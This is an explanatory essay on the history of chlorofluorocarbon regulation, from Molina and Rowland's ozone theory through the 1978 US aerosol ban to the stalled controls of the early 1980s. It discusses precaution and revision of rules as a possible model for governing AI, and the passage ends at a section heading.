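# Chlorofluorocarbon regulation: action before proof, later tightening, and its use as a guide for AI

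## How CFCs destroy ozone, and what it means to act before proof

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers once put into spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. They destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. Two chemists proposed the mechanism in 1974, and over the next four decades governments restricted CFCs and related chemicals in steps. A few countries banned most CFC spray cans, but further controls stalled. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (the Protocol), which they kept tightening until 2016. Some people who work on rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) take this history as a model, because governments began to act while the harm was still a prediction and corrected their rules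 as they learned more. Others think ozone was an unusually easy case. The chemistry of ozone loss explains why nobody could safely wait for proof.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. The Nobel organisation's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995* explains that it forms in the stratosphere when ultraviolet sunlight splits ordinary oxygen molecules and the loose atoms join other oxygen molecules. Other reactions constantly destroy ozone, so the amount in the stratosphere depends on the balance between formation and destruction. Although ozone near the ground is a pollutant that damages crops and lungs, in the stratosphere it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light before it reaches living things. Less ozone in the stratosphere therefore means more skin cancer, and probably harm to crops and animals too.

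CFCs seemed like an improvement on the ammonia, methyl chloride and sulfur dioxide used in early refrigerators, which could poison people or catch fire when they leaked. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) recounts how chemists developed the first CFCs in the 1920s and how companies quickly sold them as replacements because they did not burn and had low toxicity. DuPont marketed them as Freon, which had 15 percent of the refrigerant market by 1938. CFCs also worked well as propellants because they react with almost nothing and did not spoil the contents of spray cans. By 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year.

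Nobody worried about CFCs because they were so inert. The British scientist James Lovelock measured them in the open air and wrote in 1973 that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard". He later found this to be completely wrong, according to Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*. In the autumn of 1973, Mario Molina joined the chemist Sherwood Rowland at the University of California, Irvine, and Rowland offered him a list of projects. In a profile by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Molina recalled choosing the one about what finally happens to these gases, at a time when people thought they had no significant environmental effect.

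### From the spray can to the stratosphere

Rain, sunlight or chemical reactions remove most of the gases that people release from the lower atmosphere fairly soon. Molina and Rowland found that none of these processes removes CFCs, which barely dissolve in water, don't absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, and don't react with the molecular fragments that break down many other pollutants. CFCs therefore drift until winds carry them up to the stratosphere, which can take up to ten years according to *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated five risky technologies.

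In the stratosphere the molecules meet light that never gets to the ground. Oxygen and ozone between them filter out most short-wave ultraviolet, but they leave a partial gap at wavelengths of about 175 to 220 nanometres, and CFCs absorb light in that gap. The light knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule. For CFC-11, one of the two commonest CFCs, the reaction is:

CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

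Most of this splitting happens between 25 and 35 kilometres up, where ozone is also plentiful. The free chlorine atom then goes through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the upper line, the chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen behind. In the lower line, the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and the two oxygens pair off, which frees the chlorine to start over with another ozone molecule. Together, the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The loss of the loose atom also matters, since it might otherwise have formed new ozone.

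A chlorine atom can leave the cycle by reacting with methane to form hydrochloric acid, which does not attack ozone, but a hydroxyl radical (one oxygen and one hydrogen atom) can free the chlorine again. The atom is permanently removed only when the acid sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out. By then, by Morone and Woodhouse's figure, it may have reacted with tens of thousands of ozone molecules, which is why a modest industry could affect the atmosphere worldwide. World production of the two main CFCs in 1972 was only about 0.8 million tonnes. Molina and Rowland calculated that steady production at that rate would eventually release chlorine atoms in the stratosphere about as fast as natural processes supplied nitrogen oxides, which chemists already believed to be among the main regulators of ozone. The slow step of the chlorine cycle also runs about six times faster than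 the matching step for nitrogen oxides.

The argument also depended on how long CFCs last. Molina and Rowland estimated atmospheric lifetimes of 40 to 150 years. Their estimate has held up well. Willi and colleagues, using the 2018 United Nations assessment, give 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. A lifetime is the average time a molecule stays in the atmosphere, and the same fraction of the remaining gas is lost each year. If all releases stopped today, a fraction e^(−t/τ) of the gas would remain after t years, where τ is the lifetime. After a century, about 15 percent of the CFC-11 and 38 percent of the CFC-12 would remain.

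In the early 1970s the atmosphere held about five years' worth of CFC production. At a constant rate of release, CFCs would keep accumulating until as much broke down each year as was released. That would happen when the stock equaled the yearly release multiplied by the lifetime of the chemicals, or 40 to 150 years' worth. Molina and Rowland therefore warned that concentrations would rise to between 10 and 30 times their existing level even if production never grew again. Based on modern estimates of the lifetimes, keeping concentrations at their early-1970s level would have required cutting production by roughly 90 percent for CFC-11 and 95 percent for CFC-12. In fuller calculations, they estimated that CFCs had already destroyed about 1 percent of the ozone and would eventually destroy 15 to 20 percent if releases continued at the same rate.

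They acknowledged that their theory covered only reactions between gases, and that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on the surface of particles. Reactions on polar cloud particles later turned out to matter a great deal.

### Why waiting for the error is dangerous

Governments usually handle complicated problems by trial and error. They adopt a policy, watch its effects, and correct it. Morone and Woodhouse point out that social scientists who study decisions consider this method necessary for complex problems, because no amount of prior analysis eliminates mistakes. In one of their examples, growers sprayed orchards with arsenic compounds in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed as usual, and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers to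 wait until the trees had finished blossoming, and growers, who needed the bees, quickly did so. The mistake was local and easy to notice, and the harm was limited to some bees.

Morone and Woodhouse reduce the conditions for this sort of learning to two, and CFCs met neither. The effects of errors must be "bearably mild", and intelligible feedback must arrive fairly soon after the policy starts.

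The trial was global and could not be contained, because CFCs released anywhere mix throughout the atmosphere. That also ruled out a strategy Morone and Woodhouse describe for cases where feedback is slow, which is to try several approaches at once and keep the one that works. The builders of the first atomic bomb did this with methods of enriching uranium. But a country that banned CFCs and a country that did not would live under the same ozone layer, so comparing the ozone above them could not show which country had been right.

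Evidence of ozone loss was also slow to appear and hard to distinguish from natural variation. The amount of ozone over a given place can change by as much as a quarter from day to day, and it varies with season and latitude. Most scientists in the mid-1970s therefore doubted that direct measurements could confirm the theory until about 5 percent of the ozone was gone. Willi and colleagues note that researchers at the time expected noticeable losses only around the middle of the twenty-first century if emissions continued.

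Scientists quickly tested the parts of the theory they could. By late 1975 Arthur Schmeltekopf of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had balloon air samples showing that CFCs reached the stratosphere in the predicted amounts and grew scarcer above about 15 kilometres, as they should if light was breaking them up. In the laboratory, ultraviolet light released chlorine atoms from CFCs. Within about a year of the theory's publication, even the affected companies accepted these early steps. But nobody could yet show an actual loss of ozone caused by CFCs, which a sceptic could reasonably ask to see. In the ozone story, "before proof" means before that loss was shown, when the theory already had substantial support.

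If regulators had waited for a clear 5 percent ozone loss and then banned every CFC overnight, the gas already in the air would have kept drifting upward and splitting for decades. According to NOAA, levels of methyl chloroform, a short-lived solvent, fall quickly when emissions fall, whereas CFC-11 and CFC-12 respond slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's notice *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives around 2066 as the date when ozone over the Antarctic should return to its 1980 level, nearly eighty years after governments signed the Protocol. The seasonal Antarctic hole in 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). Recovery remains on course. Unusual weather enlarged the 2026 hole, but it could do so only because so much of the old chlorine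 is still in the atmosphere.

### Weak and strong precaution

Precautionary action, the alternative to waiting, means restricting an activity because harm is plausible and serious, before anyone has shown that the harm occurs. Molina and Rowland used this reasoning in 1974 to call for a ban on CFCs in convenience products such as deodorant and hairspray, and a few governments soon imposed such bans.

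People mean different things by precaution, and much of the disagreement over it comes from confusing them. In its weak form, precaution means that uncertainty alone is not a reason to delay action against a serious threat. Somebody must still produce credible grounds for concern, and regulators may weigh the cost of acting. In its strong form, precaution puts the burden of proof on those promoting a new activity. Morone and Woodhouse describe this end of the range as treating the activity as dangerous until its promoters show otherwise, so even faint suspicion is enough to withhold approval. At the opposite end, which they say American practice approached earlier in the twentieth century, an activity counts as safe until the government proves it dangerous.

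Regulators can act at many different levels of proof. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a collection of case studies on ignored warnings, names four that might justify action: scientifically based suspicion, reasonable grounds for concern, the balance of evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. It recommends choosing a level openly, since each one distributes costs and benefits differently among people. By 1975 the case against CFCs had surely passed reasonable grounds for concern. Whether it had reached the balance of evidence depended on how much weight one gave to a chain of steps that had all been confirmed except the last, which nobody had observed.

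The history of CFCs shows why strong precaution is attractive. Weak precaution needs a warning, and for over forty years there was none. The European Environment Agency calls this condition ignorance. It differs from risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their odds, and from uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but cannot assign odds. Morone and Woodhouse recount that scientists had warned from about 1970 that exhaust from supersonic airliners might deplete the ozone layer, but until Molina and Rowland's work nobody had listed ozone loss among the possible outcomes of using CFCs. The agency's editors argue that there were still reasons for caution. CFCs were new to nature, were known to persist, and would spread everywhere, so anyone could have deduced that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. A regulator who screened chemicals for persistence might have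 stopped CFCs without knowing about the chlorine cycle.

But such a regulator in the 1930s would have kept ammonia and sulfur dioxide in people's kitchens because of a danger no one could name, and people would have been poisoned as a result. Strict rules of this kind also tend to work less well over time. Morone and Woodhouse give the example of the Delaney Clause, an American law that forbids adding any cancer-causing substance to food in any amount, whatever its benefits. As instruments improved, chemists could find traces of questionable substances in virtually all foods, and regulators rarely applied the clause. The objection seems stronger against permanent bans than against temporary ones, so it matters whether precautions can be revised.

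### Protect, learn, revise

Morone and Woodhouse set out to explain why, despite many frightening predictions, risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. Luck was one candidate. They came to think that regulators had also been feeling their way toward a method, mostly without knowing it, and they wrote the method down as a scheme with three parts:

1. Protect against the possible hazard, and do so conservatively, preparing for the worst case and not just the likely one.
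2. Reduce the uncertainty, by testing the risks deliberately and by monitoring experience, with the most important unknowns first.
3. Revise the original precautions as knowledge improves. Tighten them if the risk looks worse than feared, and loosen them if it looks better.

This is still a form of trial and error, but regulators plan ahead so that they can survive their errors and notice them early. A ban under this scheme limits the damage while people find out whether the activity is dangerous, without being a final judgement that it is. Short of a total ban, regulators can contain the hazard physically, forbid only the riskiest uses, cap the total quantity, or prepare to soften the consequences. Morone and Woodhouse found that most regulators combined several of these, because outright prohibition is usually impractical and cleaning up afterwards is usually incomplete.

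Their best example is recombinant DNA research, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, which raised fears of new epidemics in the mid-1970s. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) at first prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for all others. For the more dangerous of these, containment included using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Researchers then tested whether the fears were justified. In one test, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the standard laboratory bacteria, all of which died within days. As results came in, the NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any category of experiment.

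Some critics suspected that scientists had agreed so quickly that the risks were small partly because it suited them. The NIH was paying for the research it regulated, and scientists had an obvious interest in being left alone. Morone and Woodhouse did not find the charge persuasive. They pointed out that the Atomic Energy Commission had also both funded and regulated nuclear power, yet experts disputed reactor safety in public for years. They thought experts agreed about gene splicing because its risks could be tested by experiment, while those of reactors mostly could not. A government-sponsored study in 1975 put the chance of the worst plausible reactor accident at one in a billion per reactor per year. Physicists disputed the uncertainties in this estimate, and testing it would have required melting down many reactors.

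The comparison suggests that the scheme's weak spot is its reliance on its middle part, testing and monitoring. If these cannot reduce the uncertainty, regulators have no good basis for tightening or loosening the rules, and the outcome will depend on who is more stubborn. Morone and Woodhouse admit that gene splicing was the easiest of their cases because it could be both contained and tested. They also leave open how cautious the initial precautions should be, which they treat as a matter of judgement as well as science.

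Ozone is an awkward case because containment was impossible and testing was only partly possible. Morone and Woodhouse say in one chapter that scientists agreed quickly because the theory could be tested, but in another they put ozone at the untestable extreme because nobody can run a realistic simulation of the whole atmosphere. Both descriptions are fair, since scientists could check the separate reactions in a laboratory or from a balloon but not their combined effect on the ozone layer. Regulators had to decide how far successful tests of the parts justified confidence about the whole.

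Morone and Woodhouse thought American ozone policy had followed a sensible sequence with serious gaps, but their account stops in 1985, before the Montreal Protocol and most of what makes the case famous. The longer record allows a harder test of whether governments protected the ozone layer early, learned more, and then revised their rules accordingly. A further question is whether governments could regulate AI that way, when the hazard is a technology that changes month by month.

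## The aerosol bans of the 1970s

Molina and Rowland published their theory in June 1974. In March 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants in most spray cans, although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Shoppers, a few companies and some states and cities had acted first. By the time the federal ban took effect, CFC emissions from American spray cans had already fallen by about two-fifths.

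### Shoppers, companies and states

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, helped Molina and Rowland publicize their findings. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes a press conference at which the two chemists warned that losing 10 percent of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. They urged people to boycott CFC hairsprays, deodorants and pesticides.

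CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* reportedly suggested that the two chemists were Soviet KGB agents. Andersen and colleagues, who worked on ozone policy themselves, criticize this campaign but credit the manufacturers with some early curiosity. In 1972, two years before the theory appeared, DuPont invited other CFC makers to discuss where their gases ended up and whether the gases could harm plants or animals. Nineteen companies then formed a panel that eventually funded at least $20 million of research at universities and government laboratories.

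Companies that filled spray cans had less at stake than companies that made the gas, and some of them broke with the rest of the industry. SC Johnson, a maker of household products, dropped CFCs from all its aerosols in 1975. By the company's account, one industry executive argued that it should wait for a longer study instead of acting on "emotion". Sam Johnson, its chief executive, said only that the company's researchers had confirmed that the hypothesis "may be possible". Mennen and Gillette followed, and the three firms advertised against CFC products.

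Andersen and colleagues seem to exaggerate when they write that almost every American company had switched away from CFCs before the federal ban. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), spray cans released 511 million pounds (about 230,000 tonnes) of CFCs in 1973 and still released about 300 million pounds in 1977.

State legislatures considered aerosol bills in 1975, and local businesses opposed them. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) record one witness warning that such a bill would make it harder to attract warehouses to the state. A spokesman for air-conditioning contractors pointed out that his trade used the same kind of gas, and said a line had to be drawn somewhere.

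Oregon became the first state to ban CFC aerosols. Some accounts date the ban to 1975 and others to 1977, and both dates have support. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* lists it under June 1975, but under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Prohibition on sale or promotion; exemption for medical use* (2021), sales became illegal only after 1 March 1977. Oregon's lawmakers explained their reasons in the statutes, citing estimates that the chemicals had already destroyed 0.5 to 1 percent of the ozone and that the loss would reach 13 percent by 2014 if production kept growing by 10 percent a year. They also noted that stopping production immediately would still leave a loss of about 3.5 percent by 1990. The cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor also acted, and Minnesota passed its own law in June 1977, with exemptions for inhalers, other medical uses and the care of electronic equipment.

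### From the task force to the federal rule

Federal officials took longer to act. In June 1975 a government task force called CFCs "a legitimate cause for concern". According to Morone and Woodhouse, its members assumed that CFCs should be removed from spray cans, and also wanted to keep them out of new refrigerators and air conditioners unless new evidence contradicted the existing data. The government did not go nearly that far in the 1970s. But the task force deferred the decision until the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, had reviewed the evidence. In July the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected an NRDC request for a ban, saying there was too little evidence of harm to the ozone layer.

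The Academy reported in September 1976. Its reviewers upheld the theory and estimated that continued releases would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone. However, the committee that made the recommendations advised the government to wait up to two years while researchers made more measurements. It thought the delay would have a small effect, though it was not sure how small.

Within weeks the FDA and EPA announced a phase-out, taking the Academy's scientific findings as sufficient reason to start. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also changed its mind and announced that it had granted the NRDC's petition. The timetable suggests a compromise, although Morone and Woodhouse describe EPA as going ahead despite the Academy's advice to wait. Drafting the rule and hearing objections took up most of the two years. The FDA pointed out in the final rule of 17 March 1978 (copy in the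 Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I*, 2024) that its deadlines fell after the Academy's waiting period. If new measurements had cleared CFCs in the meantime, the agencies could have withdrawn the rule before anyone had to obey it.

Congress also set a standard of proof for CFCs in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977. EPA could restrict them in spray cans if they could "reasonably be anticipated" to endanger public health or welfare, so it could act on a credible prediction without proof that anyone had been injured. Congress gave the agency until late 1978 to decide. The ban itself was issued under other laws. The FDA used its authority over food, drugs and cosmetics, and EPA used the new Toxic Substances Control Act. The FDA interpreted its own law much like the Clean Air Act test, and said it did not have to wait for actual injury before protecting the public.

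The ban took effect in three steps. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosol products on 15 October 1978, and companies had to stop filling cans with them on 15 December. From 15 April 1979 nobody could ship the remaining stock across state lines, but shops could sell what they already had.

The agencies exempted some uses as essential, including asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, some insecticides and sprays for maintaining aircraft. To get an exemption from the FDA, a manufacturer had to show that its spray provided a substantial public benefit that people could not get in another form. The FDA refused one to the maker of a dry shampoo for hospital patients because a pump could also deliver the powder. It refused another for a sterile lubricant used on food machinery. It also withdrew an exemption it had proposed in 1977 for sprays that preserve cell samples for cancer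 tests.

The rule still allowed CFCs in spray cans as solvents and active ingredients, which did not count as propellants, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The CFCs in some other pressurised products also fell outside the definition of a propellant. EPA did not ban party streamers and noise horns that ran on CFCs until a later rule, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993).

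### What scientists knew by 1978

By the end of 1975, balloon samples and laboratory tests had shown that CFCs reach the stratosphere and that ultraviolet light splits them. Showing that the freed chlorine attacks ozone in the real atmosphere was harder. Scientists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory looked for the hydrochloric acid that some of this chlorine should form. Using balloons and high-flying U-2 aircraft, they found more of the acid in the upper atmosphere than lower down, which meant it was forming there rather than rising from the ground.

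Other researchers then detected chlorine atoms and chlorine monoxide, the two substances that alternate in the ozone-destroying cycle. A NASA workshop combined these measurements with laboratory data on reaction rates and concluded that chlorine was destroying ozone in the high stratosphere. The FDA quoted this conclusion in its rule and emphasized the word "is".

By 1978, chlorine was destroying some ozone, but nobody could show that the total amount overhead was falling. Direct measurements went back to the late 1950s, but most experts expected natural variation to hide any loss smaller than about 5 percent, and estimates of the loss so far were around 1 percent or less. The absence of an observed loss was therefore no evidence against the theory.

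Several people who wrote to the FDA disputed this limit and asked the agency to wait until a small abnormal change was found in the ozone records. They cited a statistical analysis by W. J. Hill and colleagues, who argued that careful study of the records could reveal one. The FDA judged that the method was not sensitive enough to protect the public.

The size of the eventual ozone loss was far less certain than the mechanism. By the time of the final rule, NASA's best estimate had risen to between 10.8 and 16.5 percent for continued releases at the 1975 rate, roughly double the Academy's figure from a year earlier. The main reason was that chemists had badly misjudged the speed of a single reaction, between nitric oxide and a fragment made of one hydrogen and two oxygen atoms. In calculations using the corrected speed, chlorine destroyed much more ozone and nitrogen oxides destroyed less.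 In an update of December 1977, the Academy acknowledged that "major upheavals" of this sort had dominated the field, though it thought they were becoming less likely.

The computer models also had visible faults. Most treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, which ignored differences between the tropics and the poles. About 50 kilometres up, one satellite had recorded four times as much ozone as the models calculated. Manufacturers thought this was a serious warning, since the chemistry at that height should have been comparatively simple. The FDA replied that so little of the total ozone lies that high that a large error there would barely change the predicted loss, but it did not explain why the models were wrong.

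### The argument over waiting

About $400 to $450 million a year in CFC product sales was at stake in the United States alone, and an industry spokesman asked for "a better test in nature before demolishing a major industry". Raymond McCarthy, a research manager at DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress in December 1974 that the company would stop making the compounds if creditable scientific data showed that people could not use them without a threat to health. DuPont repeated the pledge in newspaper advertisements in 1975.

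DuPont's critics could later hold it to the pledge. But the company did not specify who would judge the data, or whether confirming the mechanism would be enough to make it stop. If DuPont meant to wait for a measured loss of ozone, it would stop only after about 5 percent was gone, with decades' worth of CFCs still rising toward the ozone layer.

The American Chemical Society told the FDA that no regulation had ever rested on an unverified scientific projection and that this one would set "a very dangerous precedent". It also argued, more convincingly, that one or two more years of CFC releases would have very little effect on the ozone layer. The Academy's committee had said much the same.

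Manufacturers added that sales of CFC propellants had already dropped by 40 percent, so they calculated that the government could wait another year without exceeding the damage it had originally feared. They also worried about replacements. Two promising ones, HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b, had caused mutations in a bacterial test, and DuPont and Allied Chemical advised against using them in consumer sprays until more testing showed they were safe.

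The FDA agreed that regulators should not respond to every prediction of ozone loss, but argued that this one was different because scientists from government, universities and industry had examined it closely and confirmed several of its parts. It answered the objection about replacements by saying that manufacturers had other options, including mechanical pumps, and that these uses were not essential. It answered the objection about falling sales by saying that world production had not fallen much, and that the doubling of the predicted loss outweighed the decline in American sales.

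The FDA noted that further research often raises new questions, so nobody could say how long it would take to settle the remaining ones. The chemists were probably right that waiting a single year made little difference, but they could have said the same every year while CFCs kept accumulating. The FDA promised to suspend or withdraw the rule promptly if new research justified it, and anyone could petition for that. A mistaken ban could therefore be lifted after costing some money, but nobody could recover CFCs from the air.

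The agency did not claim to know the harm precisely, but argued that officials could judge whether the problem was important or trivial even if an estimate of extra skin cancers was wrong by a factor of two to four. This seems the strongest part of its reply. A decision about hairspray needs less accuracy than one about refrigerating food, because much less is lost if it is wrong.

### Why spray cans came first

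Spray cans were an unusually attractive target for regulation. In the mid-1970s they accounted for over half of all CFC use in the United States. Their share of emissions was higher, about 60 percent according to the CPSC, because a spray can releases its gas within months while a refrigerator keeps it for years. The 230,000 tonnes of CFCs used in American spray cans in 1973 equaled more than a quarter of the world's 1972 production of the two main CFCs.

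Replacing the CFCs was easy as well. Americans bought 2.4 billion aerosol cans a year, and at least half already used other propellants. Products without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. Andersen and colleagues report that the price difference was big enough for Mexico's aerosol industry to organise its own switch, with government support.

The EPA estimated that the aerosol industry would lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years, and that consumers would save between $58 million and $240 million a year. These ranges overlap, so the ban may have cost the country very little overall, but particular people bore the losses. The FDA expected about 1,700 jobs to disappear over 18 months, mostly at firms that made cans and valves or filled the cans. Some small fillers would struggle to raise the money to convert their equipment and might close. Pump makers could produce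 only about 300 million pumps a year at first, so there would be shortages.

One commenter suggested a tax instead of a ban. The FDA doubted that a tax would reduce sales enough. Its more basic objection was that people willing to pay extra for their deodorant would be deciding how much risk everyone else had to bear.

EPA later calculated that the ban reduced the use of CFCs in American aerosols by about 95 percent, eliminating nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption, but not all of that reduction was due to the federal rule. If the 95 percent is counted from the 1973 level, more than two-fifths of the reduction had already happened by 1977, before any federal deadline. Some of this early decline probably came from companies that expected a ban. The FDA attributed much of the decline to publicity about the harm CFCs might do, and took the fall in sales as a sign that the public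 supported the rule.

Morone and Woodhouse see the ban as a way to gain time. It removed the largest and least valuable source of emissions at a tolerable cost while scientists worked out how serious the problem was. The ban did not cover the other 40 percent of American emissions, which came from uses such as refrigerators and air conditioners, where substitutes were poorer and people had more to lose. In 1977 the agencies said they would propose rules for these uses the following year. By October 1978 they expected only to decide during 1979 whether such rules were necessary.

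### Other countries

Few governments followed. Sweden, which often gets credit for the first national ban, decided before the United States but started only after the Americans had finished. Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) dates the Swedish decision to 23 January 1978, nearly two months before the American rule. According to EPA's announcement of October 1978, Sweden would begin to stop the use of CFCs in aerosols on 30 June 1979, after the last American deadline in April of that year.

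In October 1978, Canada was still relying on voluntary cuts while it prepared regulations. Morone and Woodhouse write that only Canada and Sweden had joined the American ban by 1980, and that Norway and Denmark followed soon after. Accounts that date all of these countries' bans on CFC sprays to 1978 therefore date some of them too early. Andersen and colleagues also list a Dutch ban, but in 1978 the Netherlands required only a label.

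The European Community, which included Britain, France, West Germany and Denmark, chose a much weaker measure. Its decision, published on 3 April 1980 according to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), required member states to ensure that companies cut the CFCs they put into aerosols by at least 30 percent from 1976 levels by the end of 1981. Member states also had to prevent any increase in capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12.

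Morone and Woodhouse explain such reluctance partly by incentives. A country that restricts a product bears the cost itself, while every country shares the benefit to the atmosphere. This explains refrigerators well but spray cans less well, since the substitutes for spray cans were cheaper and consumers stood to gain. The resistance came from businesses that would lose from the change. Andersen and colleagues describe the British producer Imperial Chemical Industries as sceptical and obstructive, and they report that European aerosol companies denied having alternatives. Yet after the American ban, the European sprays sold in the United States contained no CFCs.

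The limit on production capacity was less strict than it sounded. European factories could already produce more than they were selling, and forecasters expected some of that capacity to stay idle until about the end of the century. Companies could therefore increase output for years without adding capacity, and Morone and Woodhouse concluded that the limit had no real effect on emissions.

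## The stalled second round of controls, 1979 to 1985

In April 1980 EPA's deputy administrator, Barbara Blum, told governments meeting in Oslo that the United States would propose holding its CFC production at the 1979 level, about 551 million pounds (250,000 tonnes) a year (Blum 1980, *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). The cap would have covered CFCs used in refrigerators and foams and as solvents, which the aerosol ban had not restricted. EPA never issued the rule. Other governments did little more, and the treaty they signed in 1985 set no limits on CFCs.

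### The changing estimates of ozone loss

Blum justified the cap with a new estimate. Late in 1979, the National Research Council of the National Academy of Sciences calculated that steady CFC releases at the 1977 rate would eventually destroy 16.5 percent of the ozone, with half of the loss coming within 35 years. The projected total loss was more than double the Council's figure from three years earlier. Morone and Woodhouse recount that the Council then lowered its estimate twice.

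| Council's report | Estimated eventual ozone loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7 percent | (first estimate) |
| 1979 | about 16.5 percent | Corrected speed of one nitric oxide reaction |
| 1982 | 6 to 12 percent | Faster reactions that use up hydroxyl radicals |
| 1983–84 | 2 to 4 percent | Further revisions of the chemistry |

The 1979 increase came mostly from the misjudged reaction that had already raised NASA's estimate before the aerosol ban. The decrease that followed also came from laboratory measurements. EPA commissioned an update in 1981, which became the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982). The atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone listed the changes in an appendix, *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*. Hydroxyl radicals reacted faster than chemists had thought with nitric acid,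 hydrogen peroxide, peroxynitric acid and one other substance. Peroxynitric acid also broke up more slowly in sunlight. With the new rates, the models predicted fewer hydroxyl radicals below about 30 kilometres. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrochloric acid, so with less of it, more chlorine stays in a form that cannot attack ozone.

The new rates were probably better than the old ones, because they brought the models closer to the amounts of chlorine monoxide that balloon instruments had measured at those heights. But several of the important molecules had not yet been detected in the atmosphere, and Cicerone wrote that it would not be surprising if the estimates kept swinging. In *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, written for a 1985 international assessment, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues asked several groups of modellers, including one at DuPont, to calculate the ozone loss from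 steady releases at the 1980 rate. Small changes in several reaction rates had pushed the estimate up again, and the answers ranged from about 5 to 9 percent.

Although other parts of the forecast changed, chemists consistently expected chlorine to destroy a large share of the ozone around 40 kilometres up, and Cicerone wrote that there was no serious doubt about this. They disagreed about what would happen lower down, where most of the ozone is. Measurements were consistent with this. *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a rule proposed by EPA, reported that ozone at about 40 kilometres had fallen by 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year during the 1970s, while total overhead ozone showed no significant trend because ozone had increased in the lower atmosphere.

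The revisions also look smaller when compared with the Council's own margin of error. Its 1979 estimate was 16.5 percent, plus or minus 11.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 28 percent, which covers the whole 1982 range. An official who took that margin seriously in 1979 would have had little reason to change course in 1982.

### The growth rate inside each estimate

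The estimates depended on chemistry and on future CFC production, which chemists had no special ability to predict. The usual headline figure assumed constant releases, which few people in 1979 expected. The RAND Corporation, a research institute working for EPA, forecast that American production would grow by 7 percent a year, doubling roughly every ten years, and industry data suggested growth of about 9 percent abroad. The Council calculated in 1979 that 7 percent growth until 2000 would raise the eventual loss to at least 30 percent, about as large a change as several years of laboratory work had made.

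The same thing happened with the Council's 1984 report, the most reassuring one. Its headline estimate was an ozone loss of 2 to 4 percent, and the committee even suggested that ozone might increase by 1 percent. The report also acknowledged that ozone could fall by as much as 10 percent by 2040 under certain circumstances, but both the Council and the newspapers emphasised the lower figure. Morone and Woodhouse criticise the committees for never setting out separate forecasts for low, medium and high growth. Without them, officials could not check whether actual use was staying within the range they had judged acceptable. Morone and Woodhouse do not accuse the committees of hiding their guesses about growth.

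Johnston and colleagues set out separate cases in which CFC emissions grew by 0, 1.5 or 3 percent a year. They also allowed for other gases that people were adding to the air. Methane ties up chlorine as hydrochloric acid, and carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. In the model at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, raising chlorine to 8 parts per billion, about six times the level without CFCs, eventually reduced total ozone by 5.7 percent. The loss fell to 2.8 percent if methane also doubled and nitrous oxide rose by a fifth. If carbon dioxide doubled as well, ozone increased by 0.2 percent.

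This result was little cause for reassurance, because it relied on one kind of pollution to offset another, and the offset was limited. With chlorine at 15 parts per billion, the same mixture of gases still produced an ozone loss of 4.6 percent. Another group's model gave a loss of about 5 percent even at the lower chlorine level. In every model used to run the milder case, ozone at 40 kilometres fell by at least a third.

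Actual growth soon exceeded the highest of the three cases. According to EPA's 1987 proposed rule, world CFC production grew an average of 5 percent a year from 1983.

### The cap and its permits

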